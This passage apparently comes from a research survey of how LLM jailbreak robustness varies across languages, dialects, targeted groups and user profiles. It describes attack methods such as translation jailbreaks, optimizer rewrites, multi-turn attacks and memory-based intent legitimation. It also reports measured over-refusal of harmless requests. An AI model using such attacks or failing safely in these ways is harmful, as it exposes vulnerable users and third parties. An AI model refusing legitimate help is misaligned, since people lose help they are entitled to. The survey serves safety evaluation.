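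In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven models in isiZulu (Zulu), isiXhosa, Kiswahili (Swahili) and Afrikaans. The models are mostly from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Translation alone rarely worked as a jailbreak. Only DeepSeek-V3 had a success rate above 10%, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili.

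English had the lowest rate of harmful answers for every model, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant. With 47 prompts per language, the test could easily have missed a gap of a few percentage points. Marx and Dunaiski kept only prompts whose machine translations scored unusually well when translated back into English, so garbled requests are unlikely to explain the low rates. GPT-5.2's low rate on TukaBench's direct translations into African languages is consistent with these results.

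### Less harmful answers in Korean

Lee and colleagues, of the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, wrote or adapted 1,235 attack prompts about weapons, terrorism, crime and leaks of sensitive information, and had professional translators put them into Korean. For 670 of the prompts, they also varied the setting by replacing American agencies and places with Korean ones. They expected the Korean versions to get more harmful help from the 14 models they tested than the originals did, but the Korean versions got less. This surprised them, so they ran the MultiJail test as a check.

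Their score measures how much harm an answer could do, so it is not an attack success rate. Each prompt comes with up to seven yes-or-no questions about what the answer reveals, each weighted from 1 to 3 for severity. Refusals score zero. If a prompt has three questions with weights 1, 2 and 3, and an answer reveals only what the third one covers, the answer scores 3 out of 6, or 50%.

On the 565 prompts with no particular national setting, 12 of the 14 models scored lower in Korean than in English. The average drop was about 10 points, and Mistral Large 3 dropped 28. On the other 670 prompts, moving the setting to Korea lowered the score by about 4 points on average. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a detailed answer about acquiring an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused the same request about the Korean city of Incheon, citing local law.

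Korean safeguards might be stronger, or translation might have weakened the attacks. Experts had refined the English prompts through repeated trials against models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, so the prompts may work less well in any other language. To distinguish between the two explanations, Lee and colleagues reduced every prompt to a short, direct request with no jailbreak tactics and measured how often the models complied.

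The average difference between the languages fell from about 10 points to 0.9, but this average combines opposite results. Five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average. Five open models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Mistral Large 3, complied more often in Korean, by 6 points. The apparent safety of Korean in the open models therefore came from attacks that had become less effective, while some of it in the closed models seems to come from the models themselves.

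Some of the extra caution in Korean is indiscriminate. The models refused about 7 percentage points more of the attack prompts in Korean, and in some cases up to about twice as many harmless requests. But when Lee and colleagues excluded refusals, 12 of the 14 models still gave significantly less harmful content in Korean.

The judges were also less accurate in Korean, which could have produced part of the difference. When people labeled a sample of 97 tasks, all five models in the sample still did better in Korean, though the difference was significant for only two. Korean is far better represented in training data than Zulu or Hmong, so these results don't show that translation weakens attacks in general.

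### Attacks can change which language is weakest

The ranking of languages should depend on the attack if a jailbreak tuned to English works less well in Korean. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested this with six models in ten languages in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* They sent each model 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set, first unmodified and then with each of two published jailbreaks. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from three of the models, both to plain requests and to requests using a jailbreak prompt optimized against GPT-4o.

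| | English | Chinese | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, plain | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, jailbreak | 0.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 13.0 | 47.5 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o, jailbreak | 15.0 | 32.5 | 5.0 | 82.0 | 37.5 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 6.0 | 15.0 | 46.5 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
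| Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreak | 94.5 | 85.0 | 90.5 | 72.5 | 81.0 | 60.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4, the only 2025 model among the six, looks about equally safe in every language tested when the requests are plain. The differences in its first row are a few answers out of 200 and could be chance. With the jailbreak, it gave no unsafe answers in English but answered nearly half of the requests unsafely in Swahili, Chinese and Turkish. Atil and colleagues suggest that the model recognizes this kind of trick in English. If so, it often fails to recognize the same trick in other languages, including Chinese, which has plenty of training text.

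Llama 3.1 8B has the opposite pattern. English was by far its safest language in the table for plain requests but its least safe with the jailbreak, possibly because a jailbreak works only if the model can follow its instructions, and a small model follows instructions better in English than in Telugu. The judge labeled invalid answers separately, but the published rates count only unsafe ones, so some of Llama's apparent robustness in Telugu may come from invalid answers.

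Which language is worst, and how bad it is, can depend on whether a developer tests with plain requests or with the jailbreak. For Sonnet 4, the worst-group rate in this test is 6% with plain requests and 47.5% with the jailbreak.

Marx and Dunaiski also tried attacks spread over several messages, using 55 conversations in each language. These worked far more often than translation alone. Depending on the model, success rates ranged from 53% to 84% in English, 60% to 78% in Afrikaans, 42% to 71% in Kiswahili, and 22% to 58% in both isiXhosa and isiZulu. English was no longer the safest language, but the comparison favored attackers in English because the conversations came from a collection of jailbreaks that had already succeeded in that language. The models also gave more unrelated or garbled answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu.

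Native speakers then held the conversations themselves with three of the models, rewording the opening message and adapting to each reply. The success rate rose from 49% to 62% in isiZulu, from 46% to 58% in isiXhosa and from 69% to 89% in Afrikaans. It barely changed in Kiswahili, for which the researchers had only one speaker.

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor machine translation had weakened the isiZulu and isiXhosa attacks. But people also outperformed the scripts by 15 points in English, where no translation was needed, so their ability to adapt to the model's replies could account for the whole gain in isiZulu and isiXhosa. Success also depended heavily on the person, with rates for individual isiZulu speakers ranging from 29% to 79%. These figures are rough because most of the languages had only about ten conversations per model.

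### Dialects

A model that handles a standard language well could still be vulnerable in a dialect, because safety training may contain few examples of that dialect. Xu (2026), in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, tested this on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner with Shanghainese, Cantonese and classical Chinese, a literary form that people no longer speak. Each condition used the same 50 harmful requests.

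Plain requests almost always failed. They succeeded 0% to 2% of the time in English, 2% to 6% in Mandarin and 0% to 8% in the three other varieties. With 50 requests, 8% is four successes, so the test gives no good evidence that robustness is lower in the dialects than in Mandarin, but it cannot rule out a modest difference. A language model wrote the dialect versions, and speakers of Shanghainese might have worded the requests differently.

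Earlier work had reported that classical Chinese could get past safeguards when an automated optimizer rewrote the requests. Xu ran the optimizer with and without the dialect, and the success rate was 98% to 100% in every condition, including standard Mandarin. A version with no Chinese cultural content also reached 100% in English, usually on the first or second attempt. The success was therefore due to the optimizer, but a researcher who had tested it only in dialect would have attributed the success to the dialect.

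The dialects did differ in how many queries the attack needed. The full version of the optimizer needed an average of 5.1 queries to GPT-4o in Cantonese, 3.5 in Shanghainese and 2.6 in classical Chinese. Cantonese also took the most queries against DeepSeek-Reasoner, perhaps because it is more common online and the models handle it better.

The near-perfect success rates depend heavily on the scoring. An answer needed 80 points to count as a success, and 20 of them could come from a keyword bonus. When Xu had a second model score a sample of 216 answers, the success rate for the optimized attacks fell to about 89%. Without the keyword bonus, the original judge would have counted only about 5% of the sample as successes, compared with about 45% for the second judge. The contrast between plain and optimized requests also held at several lower thresholds, so it is more trustworthy than the 100%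 figure.

### Larger gaps across 79 languages

The evidence so far suggests that translation alone has lost most of its effectiveness against leading models, but *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) reports much higher rates of unsafe answers. Migone tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, many more than the other tests covered. Migone took requests that a model had answered safely in English and measured how often it answered them unsafely after translation. This "average bypass rate" ranged from 21.9% for the most robust model to 44.4% for the least robust.

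The choice of languages could explain part of the disagreement. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the study, with ten models and about 210,000 answers. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan language families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the unsafe rate in an Indo-European language were 20%, the rate in the other two families would be roughly 29% to 32%. Of MultiJail's ten languages, only Swahili belongs to either family.

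Bypass rates also measure something different from attack success rates. Language models answer with some randomness, so a request that got a safe answer in English once might have got a harmful one on a second try. If the tester translates the request before trying again, a harmful answer counts as a bypass whether or not the translation caused it.

Suppose a model is equally robust in English and Lao. Half of all requests never work in either language, and the other half work 40% of the time in both, so the attack success rate is 20% in each. Out of 100 requests in English, 80 get a safe answer: the 50 that never work and 30 of the others. When the tester translates those 80 into Lao, 12 of the 30 succeed, so the bypass rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%. Sending the same 80 requests in English again would also produce a rate of 15%.

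A tester can measure this effect by rerunning the English requests and subtracting the result. Migone's abstract gives no such baseline, so the rates of 21.9% to 44.4% may include random variation as well as the effect of translation. English paraphrases would be a useful second baseline, because a model set to answer without randomness would repeat its English answers exactly on a rerun but might still change them if someone reworded the request.

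The bypass rate also leaves out requests that stop working after translation. Let $r_E$ be the attack success rate in English and $r_L$ the rate in another language. Let $b$ be the bypass rate and $s$ the share of requests that worked in English but fail in translation. Then

$$r_L - r_E = b\,(1-r_E) - s\,r_E$$

If the English rate is 20% and the bypass rate is 25%, translation adds 20 percentage points to the rate and subtracts up to 20. Depending on $s$, the other language could be anywhere from exactly as safe as English to 20 points less safe.

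Ordinary unsafe rates do not have this problem, because random changes in the two directions cancel out on average. Welo Data also reports these rates, and for the most affected models they were 20 to 25 points higher in the low-resource languages than in English. The gap was about 15 points for a second group of models and 6 to 9 points for a third, while a fourth group had similarly high rates in every language. So random variation is unlikely to explain all of Migone's result. But Welo Data has a commercial interest in the result, since it helps AI developers build multilingual safety evaluations, and its announcement (Welo Data, 2026) presents Migone as the speaker on the research.

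Translation and judging are harder to rule out. The earlier version used commercial machine translation for all 78 languages, with people checking samples, and an automated grader to score the answers. Welo Data reports that the grader agreed well with human experts, but the joint exercise by government institutes found that judges can be far less accurate in some languages than in others. Certain language families come out worst across the models, and Migone acknowledges that this pattern is confounded with broken translations. Those families may rank lowest partly because the translation software handles them worst.

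That objection applies less to differences between models, since all ten received the same translations. Migone found that the models differ significantly in which families are weakest, and the differences remained in every check.

Migone calculated the models' average bypass rates with three versions of the condition on English safety, all meant to estimate the same quantity from the same answers, and nine of the ten models changed rank. Conditioning can have this effect because it may test each model on different requests. A model that fails on many hard requests in English is tested in translation only on the easier ones, while a model that refuses nearly everything in English is tested again on the hard ones in 78 languages. A developer choosing between two candidate models should not rely on a small difference in bypass rates.

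### Different results for the same model

The studies disagree even when they test the same model in the same language. Several researchers have tested Llama 3.1 8B, an older model. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that it gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) to 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The highest rate for any language was 10.7%, in Swahili and Bengali. Atil and colleagues also used plain requests from HarmBench, but found rates of 45% in Swahili and 54% in Bengali.

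The results for Yoruba differ even more. The model gave at most 8 unsafe answers to the 75 Yoruba requests in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, but *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark that groups languages by the resources available for them, reports a 100% attack success rate against the model in Yoruba.

Differences this large cannot be chance. They could come partly from the selection of requests, the translations or the judges. One important choice is whether to include requests that the model cannot carry out in some languages. Llama 3.1 8B reproduces English song lyrics on request but cannot write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so a test full of such requests would make Yoruba look safer than it is. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* counts only requests that the model can attempt in all six languages.

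In all of these tests, including the MultiJail test by Lee and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B was safer with plain requests in English or the best-resourced languages than in low-resource ones. But the tests give a developer little idea of whether the gap is 10 points or 60, and a release rule with a fixed limit on the worst group's rate would depend on the size of that gap.

### What holds across models

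A model's attack success rate in English does not reliably predict its rate in other languages, which can be higher or lower. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), translating HarmBench requests raised the attack success rate of the open model Olmo from 0% to 13.7%, while a Llama model was most vulnerable in English. Small open models are therefore not always weaker outside English.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a literature review from August 2026, concludes that models are significantly more vulnerable in these languages and cites the 79% result for GPT-4 as evidence. That is still a reasonable expectation for an untested model, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models of late 2025, had almost no gap in the languages MultiJail covers. It is uncertain whether they do as well in dozens of less-resourced languages, and Migone's results are a reason to doubt it.

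Robustness depends as much on the kind of attack as on the language. A small gap between languages on direct requests is a poor predictor of the gap under a jailbreak, as Claude Sonnet 4's results in Swahili and Chinese show. Results under attack are also a poor predictor of results on direct requests, since the open models that looked safer in Korean under attack were less safe in Korean when the requests were direct.

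Models also differ in the kind of error they make outside English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in English and 11 other languages. One of them refused too few harmful requests outside English. The other refused harmful requests about equally often in every language, but it refused 6.4% of harmless requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. Attack success rate does not count refusals of harmless requests, so it would not show this difference.

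## How much does protection depend on who is targeted and who is asking?

Even within one language, a model's safeguards can vary with whom a request targets and who sends it. They may respond differently to a request for abuse aimed at Muslims than to one for abuse aimed at disabled people, or to a user who mentions being 13 than to one who gives no personal details. Researchers have used jailbreaks to compare targets, but to compare users they have mostly used plain requests, many of them harmless. The results on users are therefore weaker evidence about robustness to attack.

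### Targets of hateful text

Brito and colleagues' test of hateful text, MiJaBench, has 43,961 jailbreak prompts. The 25,981 English prompts cover 13 of the 16 minority groups, and the 17,980 Portuguese prompts cover nine. The 14 models tested gave 615,454 answers.

Three language models judged each answer by majority vote. When people labeled 2,112 of the answers, the vote matched their labels 90.5% of the time, with similar accuracy in both languages. Brito and colleagues do not report accuracy by target, so a difference of a few points between two targets could come from judging errors. The judges also counted a change of subject as safe, so part of the measured defense may come from models avoiding the request.

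Within a single model, the defense rate differed by up to 42 points between targets. The table shows how far the rate for seven targets was above or below the average, in percentage points, across the models.

| Target | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jewish people | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Indigenous peoples (of the US or Brazil) | −2.1 | −1.1 |
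| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

The models protected Black people best and disabled people worst in both languages, and the other groups ranked in a similar order. The gap between the best and worst protected groups was about 20 points in English but only 9 in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues suggest that safety training is mostly in English and reflects American public debate, so the models distinguish more sharply between groups in English. The hateful statements on which the prompts were based also came from different collections in the two languages, which could explain some of the difference.

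Among the groups that appear in only one language, the models protected Mexicans well but protected Chinese people and the elderly poorly. Mexicans and Chinese people are both frequent targets of xenophobia, and Brito and colleagues conclude that the models have learned to protect particular groups rather than to recognize hatred in general.

That may be right, but the test can't fully establish it, because the requests differ in more than the name of the group. Each request builds on an existing statement about its target, and some statements are much milder than others. For example, one statement about Asians is only that they are usually short. If the statements about disabled people tend to be milder or less familiar, models might comply with more of those requests for that reason, rather than because of who is targeted. A tester could check this by putting every group's name into the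 same set of requests.

Chance is a less likely explanation. Brito and colleagues resampled the prompts 1,000 times and found a margin of error of at most 2.5 points for any group in any model. About 31% of the English results were too close to the model's average to place the group above or below it, but gaps of 10 or 20 points are far outside the margin. (Resampling the same prompts cannot reveal whether they were comparable to begin with.)

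On average, the kind of attack mattered more than the target. In English, the average defense rate was about 39% against the least effective of four kinds of attack and about 7% against the most effective. The story wrapped around a request made almost no difference. The worst-group rate for targets, like the one for languages, therefore depends heavily on which attacks the tester includes.

MiJaBench has no harmless prompts, so a model that refused every request mentioning Black people, including a request for a short biography of a Black scientist, would get a perfect defense rate for that group. Some of the apparent advantage could be over-refusal, which also harms the people it is supposed to protect. The tested models are also fairly old. They come from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 families, plus Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, so the groups may rank differently in current models.

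### Do larger models protect groups less equally?

Brito and colleagues argue that increasing a model's size makes its protection less equal across groups. Their clearest example is the Qwen-3 family, in which the largest version defends better than the smallest but less evenly. The standard deviation between groups also increased with size in the Llama family and in the Gemma 3 family, where it rose from 0.025 with 1 billion parameters to nearly 0.095 with 27 billion.

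The Qwen comparison is weaker than it looks, since the smallest version treats groups evenly only because it defends almost nobody. With about 2,000 prompts per group, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.003 across groups, so that model's 0.004 is hardly distinguishable from noise.

If every group's defense rate had grown in proportion to the average, which rose eightfold from 2% to 16%, the standard deviation across groups would have risen from 0.004 to 0.032. It actually rose to 0.062, about twice that. Protection therefore seems to have become less equal even relative to the average, but the starting figure of 0.004 is too rounded and noisy to measure by how much.

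Size does not determine the outcome, however. Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion parameters, had an average defense rate of 36%, higher than the largest Qwen-3, the largest Gemma 3 (24%) and GPT-4o mini (28%). Its standard deviation across groups was about 5.9 percentage points. Even if a single group accounted for all of that spread, that group's defense rate would be about 16%, as high as the largest Qwen-3's average over all groups.

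Developers may also train their large and small models differently, so a trend within a family may not be caused by size. Brito and colleagues raised the small Llama's defense rate further by retraining it, which also suggests that training matters more than size. A developer choosing between two model sizes has to measure both, since neither is reliably safer for the worst-protected group.

### Attackers who describe themselves

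A model may also respond differently to the same attack depending on the information it has about the user. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested this on agents, models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Each of the 176 tasks has a harmless version, a harmful version, and a harmful version with a simple published jailbreak. Yildirim ran them with no information about the user, with a short description of an ordinary job and hobbies, and with the same description plus a sentence disclosing a mental health condition.

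The table gives the percentage of jailbreak tasks that each model refused.

| | No description | Ordinary description | Description with mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.7 | 33.0 | 40.9 |
| GPT 5.2 | 56.8 | 64.2 | 56.2 |
| GPT 5-mini | 70.5 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.8 | 92.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.8 | 97.2 |
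| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.9 | 98.3 | 100.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash and the Claude models refused more often when the user disclosed a condition. The two GPT models refused less often with the disclosure than with the ordinary description alone, and DeepSeek refused nothing in any version. Much of the increase in the Claude models came from the ordinary description, so comparing only the first and last columns would overstate the effect of the disclosure. That effect was mostly modest, and many of the differences were not statistically reliable after Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons.

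Refusals of harmless tasks also increased. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of these with no description, 38.1% with the ordinary description and 46.0% with the mental health disclosure. From no description to disclosure, refusals rose by 18 points on harmless tasks and 6 points on jailbreak tasks, where the model had little room to refuse more. People who mention a mental health condition could therefore lose much legitimate help for a small gain in robustness.

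It is unclear why this happens. The models may treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability, or certain words may trigger a stricter filter. In a smaller test with three models, disclosing a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect.

Attackers can also describe themselves however they like. Gemini 3 Pro scored 22.8% for completing jailbreak tasks with no user description and about 28% with either description, so an attacker would do slightly better by adding a few lines about hobbies. When groups depend on what users say about themselves, a developer should expect attackers to claim membership in whichever group gets the most harmful help.

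### What a model remembers about a user

Many assistants store and retrieve facts from earlier conversations. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, tested whether such memories weaken safeguards. They sent plain harmful requests to five models, first without memories and then with each of five memory systems. The memories came from harmless conversations about topics like work, hobbies and plans.

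| | Attack success rate without memories | With memories, lowest to highest system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Guo and colleagues report these changes as relative increases of 15.8% to 243.7%, which correspond to about 4 to 22 percentage points. For requests about self-harm, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 1% without memories to between 20% and 40% with them.

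The proposed cause is intent legitimation, in which a harmless fact about the user makes a harmful request look innocent. For example, an assistant that remembers a user's interest in hiking mistakes a dangerous request for a question about campfires. Adding conversations on a single theme, such as depression, loneliness or money troubles, raised the success rate mainly for harmful requests related to that theme.

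This pattern could be especially bad for vulnerable users. Someone who has often talked to an assistant about depression may get less protection when asking about self-harm, although the same history should make the assistant more careful. An attacker could also exploit this pattern by holding a few harmless conversations before making a harmful request.

The result seems to conflict with Yildirim's, in which information about the user usually led to more refusals. But the models and tasks were different, and so was the information. A history of hiking trips can provide an innocent reason for a harmful request, while a bare statement that the user has a mental health condition doesn't. Developers can't assume that a model becomes safer, or less safe, when it has more information about its users, and those who offer memory should test jailbreaks with realistic memories in place.

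### Harmless questions from vulnerable users

A model can harm a user who isn't attacking it. Suppose someone asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the model suggests eating smaller portions but at least 1,200 calories a day. That advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the safety of an answer depends on the user's vulnerability. They collected answers to questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A judge then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a user with one of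 the profiles.

Without a user profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", with little difference between the three models. For users with low vulnerability, the answers scored between 5 and 6. Medium vulnerability lowered the score by up to a point for health advice but hardly changed it for financial advice.

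The models had no information about the users and the answers were identical, so the drop does not mean that the models treated vulnerable people worse. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each question. This raised the scores for highly vulnerable users from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score a judge without the profile would give. It made little difference whether they chose the facts professionals considered most relevant or those users said they would be most likely to mention, as the two lists largely overlapped.

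The judge was OpenAI's o3 model, and the researchers did not check its scores against experts' scores. They also asked for high-vulnerability profiles that combined several serious risks, which may lead a judge to lower its score almost automatically. The direction of the effect is believable, but its two-point size depends on the judge and the profiles.

These questions need no jailbreak, but the experiment is relevant to robustness because jailbreak tests also rely on a judge to decide what counts as harmful. In a hypothetical test, a jailbreak produces 100 answers about medicines, of which 5 would endanger an average reader and 15 would endanger someone at risk of overdose. A judge with no information about the reader would report a 5% success rate for both groups, although the correct rate for the vulnerable group would be 15%.

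### When the same request is safe for one user and not another

In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave the models a user profile with every request. Their test, U-SafeBench, has 157 profiles, mostly medical conditions and criminal records. It includes 1,507 requests that would be safe for most people but not for the user in the profile, such as a pregnant user's request to buy beer. Another 429 requests come with the profile of a healthy person without a criminal record, and the model should help with those.

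The 18 models, mostly from 2024 or earlier, refused an average of 18.6% of the requests that were unsafe for the user and 18.4% of the harmless ones. On average, the user's profile seems to have made almost no difference to whether they refused, though the comparison is rough because the two sets may contain different mixes of requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, refusing 63.8% of the unsafe requests, but it also refused 30.5% of the harmless ones.

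The scoring is hard to accept because it treats refusal as the only safe response. A model fails the test if it warns a user with depression about drinking alcohol and then lists the ingredients for a margarita. Many adults with depression would object to an assistant that refused to sell them drinks. A developer who trained a model to pass the test could end up denying ordinary services to people with medical conditions.

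Unlike most tests of vulnerable users, U-SafeBench also includes jailbreaks. When In and colleagues tried two published jailbreaks on 15 of the models, the average refusal rate for unsafe requests fell from 21.3% to 13.5% with one and 8.9% with the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 63.8% to 46.8% and 39.4%, respectively. Protection that depends on a user's circumstances can therefore fail under attack just as general protection can, and the attacker might also be the victim, for example when someone in a crisis is determined to get dangerous information.

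Models can also refuse one group too often. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) tested three older models on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with and without a short biography of an invented user. The 2024 version of Claude Opus refused 3.6% of the questions with no biography and 10.9% when the biography described a foreigner with little education and imperfect English. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed no such increase.

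Nationality and education had more effect together than separately. On the science questions, Claude Opus answered 95.6% correctly with no biography, 94.8% for a well-educated Iranian and 91.7% for an American with little education, but only 69.3% for an Iranian with little education. It sometimes withheld basic facts about nuclear power or anatomy that it gave to other users. A developer who tested each trait separately would have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

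Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. All the questions were harmless, so the additional refusals are over-refusal and not evidence of greater robustness. They still show that a model's willingness to answer can depend on a user's apparent background, so it would be reasonable to check whether jailbreak rates depend on it too.

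### Children and teenagers

Children's questions raise the same difficulty, since a model often can't tell that a child is asking. For *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask and sent them to 13 models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safe content, suitable language and emotional support.

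When nothing in the question suggested a child, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Rewording the questions to sound like a child's raised the scores by 0.89 on average. Telling the models in their instructions that the user was aged 7 to 11 raised them by 1.67 compared with the original questions, and every model then scored above 3.8.

These scores cannot be converted into defense rates. In the original condition, the most common fault was that answers did not suit a child's stage of development, which was true of 88% of them. Only 13.5% enabled something harmful or escalated inappropriately, and hints that a child was asking reduced that share only to 10.2%. A refusal could also count as a fault if it gave the child too little guidance, as 83.8% of answers to questions about self-harm did. A jailbreak test would have counted those refusals as successes.

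Age and language groups can also overlap. Arif and colleagues translated the questions that had no child cues into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu, and the models scored significantly lower in Urdu than in the other languages. A child-safety test in English would therefore have overestimated how well some models serve children in Pakistan.

KORA, a project that tests AI products for child safety, also found that models do much better when they know a user's age. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety and the Results are Concerning* that scores rose by 26 points on average when testers gave the child's age, though the gains listed by category range from 8 to 27 points. The test covered 32 models and 25 kinds of risk, and the models failed in nearly half of the scenarios. Newer models were not always safer. GPT-5.4, for example, scored lower than GPT-5.2. The models did worst on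 risks such as doing a child's homework, which few jailbreak tests would cover.

Finished products add settings and filters, so KORA also tested 11 apps that children use. *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports that the apps failed in 47% of 1,144 conversations. Most apps handled explicit topics such as sexual abuse and hate speech well. But ten of the 11 accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without a warning, and seven coached a child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. An AI system played the child in short English conversations, and real children may write differently or reveal more over several weeks.

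Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, tested two of Google's AI search features using accounts set up for users aged 11 and 15. According to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026), the researchers ran more than 2,600 searches, and the features failed all five tests for severe harm. Both gave instructions for making deepfakes that could be used for bullying. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) reports on 13 open models tested with scenarios involving Chinese teenagers. Even the models with the best overall scores failed in some cases.

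The most direct evidence on harmful requests from minors comes from a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, working with CNN. In late 2025, the center's researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help with 18 scenarios, including school shootings and bombings. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the ten were willing to help and that only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers. The help included maps of schools and information on where to buy weapons, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU website on child safety.

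The results of these plain requests are still evidence about jailbreak robustness, because an attacker can always leave out the jailbreak. The share of these requests that succeed is therefore a minimum for what a capable attacker could achieve. In Yildirim's test, GPT 5-mini even scored higher for completing harmful tasks without the jailbreak (16.0%) than with it (13.2%).

The chatbot test can't show that teenagers get weaker protection than adults, because the published results include no adult accounts. The chatbots might have helped anyone who asked. To find out, testers would have to send the same requests from adult and teenage accounts, with and without a jailbreak, and include harmless requests to check for over-refusal.

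## How many tests does it take to identify the worst group?

Even when testers use the same accounts, requests and judges for every group, they estimate each group's attack success rate from a limited number of attempts, so each estimate is off a little by chance. These errors mostly cancel in the average, but they affect the worst-group rate more because the group with the highest estimate tends to be one whose rate was overestimated.

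### Why the highest measured rate is too high

Suppose a model's true attack success rate is 10% in both Thai and Lao, and a short test in each language gives 8% or 12% with equal chance. The higher of the two results is 8% a quarter of the time, when both tests come out low, and 12% otherwise. It therefore averages 11%, even though the true rate in both languages is 10%.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, by Gabriel Lars Sabadin, Nicola Harding and Sarah Kingston, simulates this effect with a true error rate of 10% in every language, so the true gap is zero. The table gives the average gap the simulated tests measured, in percentage points.

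| Languages compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

All three researchers have roles at Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behavior online, but the figures are easy to check. If the true rate is $r$ and a tester makes $n$ attempts, the measured rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. For a rate of 10% and 100 attempts, that is 3 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve exceeds the lowest by about 3.08 standard errors on average, so the expected gap is 9.2 points. With 400 attempts, the standard error halves and the gap falls to 4.6 points.

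About half of this spurious gap lies above the true rate. If the true rate were 10% in each of ten languages, the measured worst-group rate would average nearly 15% with 100 attempts per language. Under a release rule that allowed no measured rate above 12%, the model would fail about nine times in ten. With 400 attempts per language, it would still fail more than half the time.

The overstatement is proportionally larger for a robust model. If the true rate is 1% in all ten languages and testers make 200 attempts in each, the highest measured rate averages about 2.2%, more than double the true rate. The overstatement almost disappears when one group is far worse than the rest. In the invented example with models X and Y, testers of X would identify group C nearly every time, and its measured rate would average its true rate of 30%.

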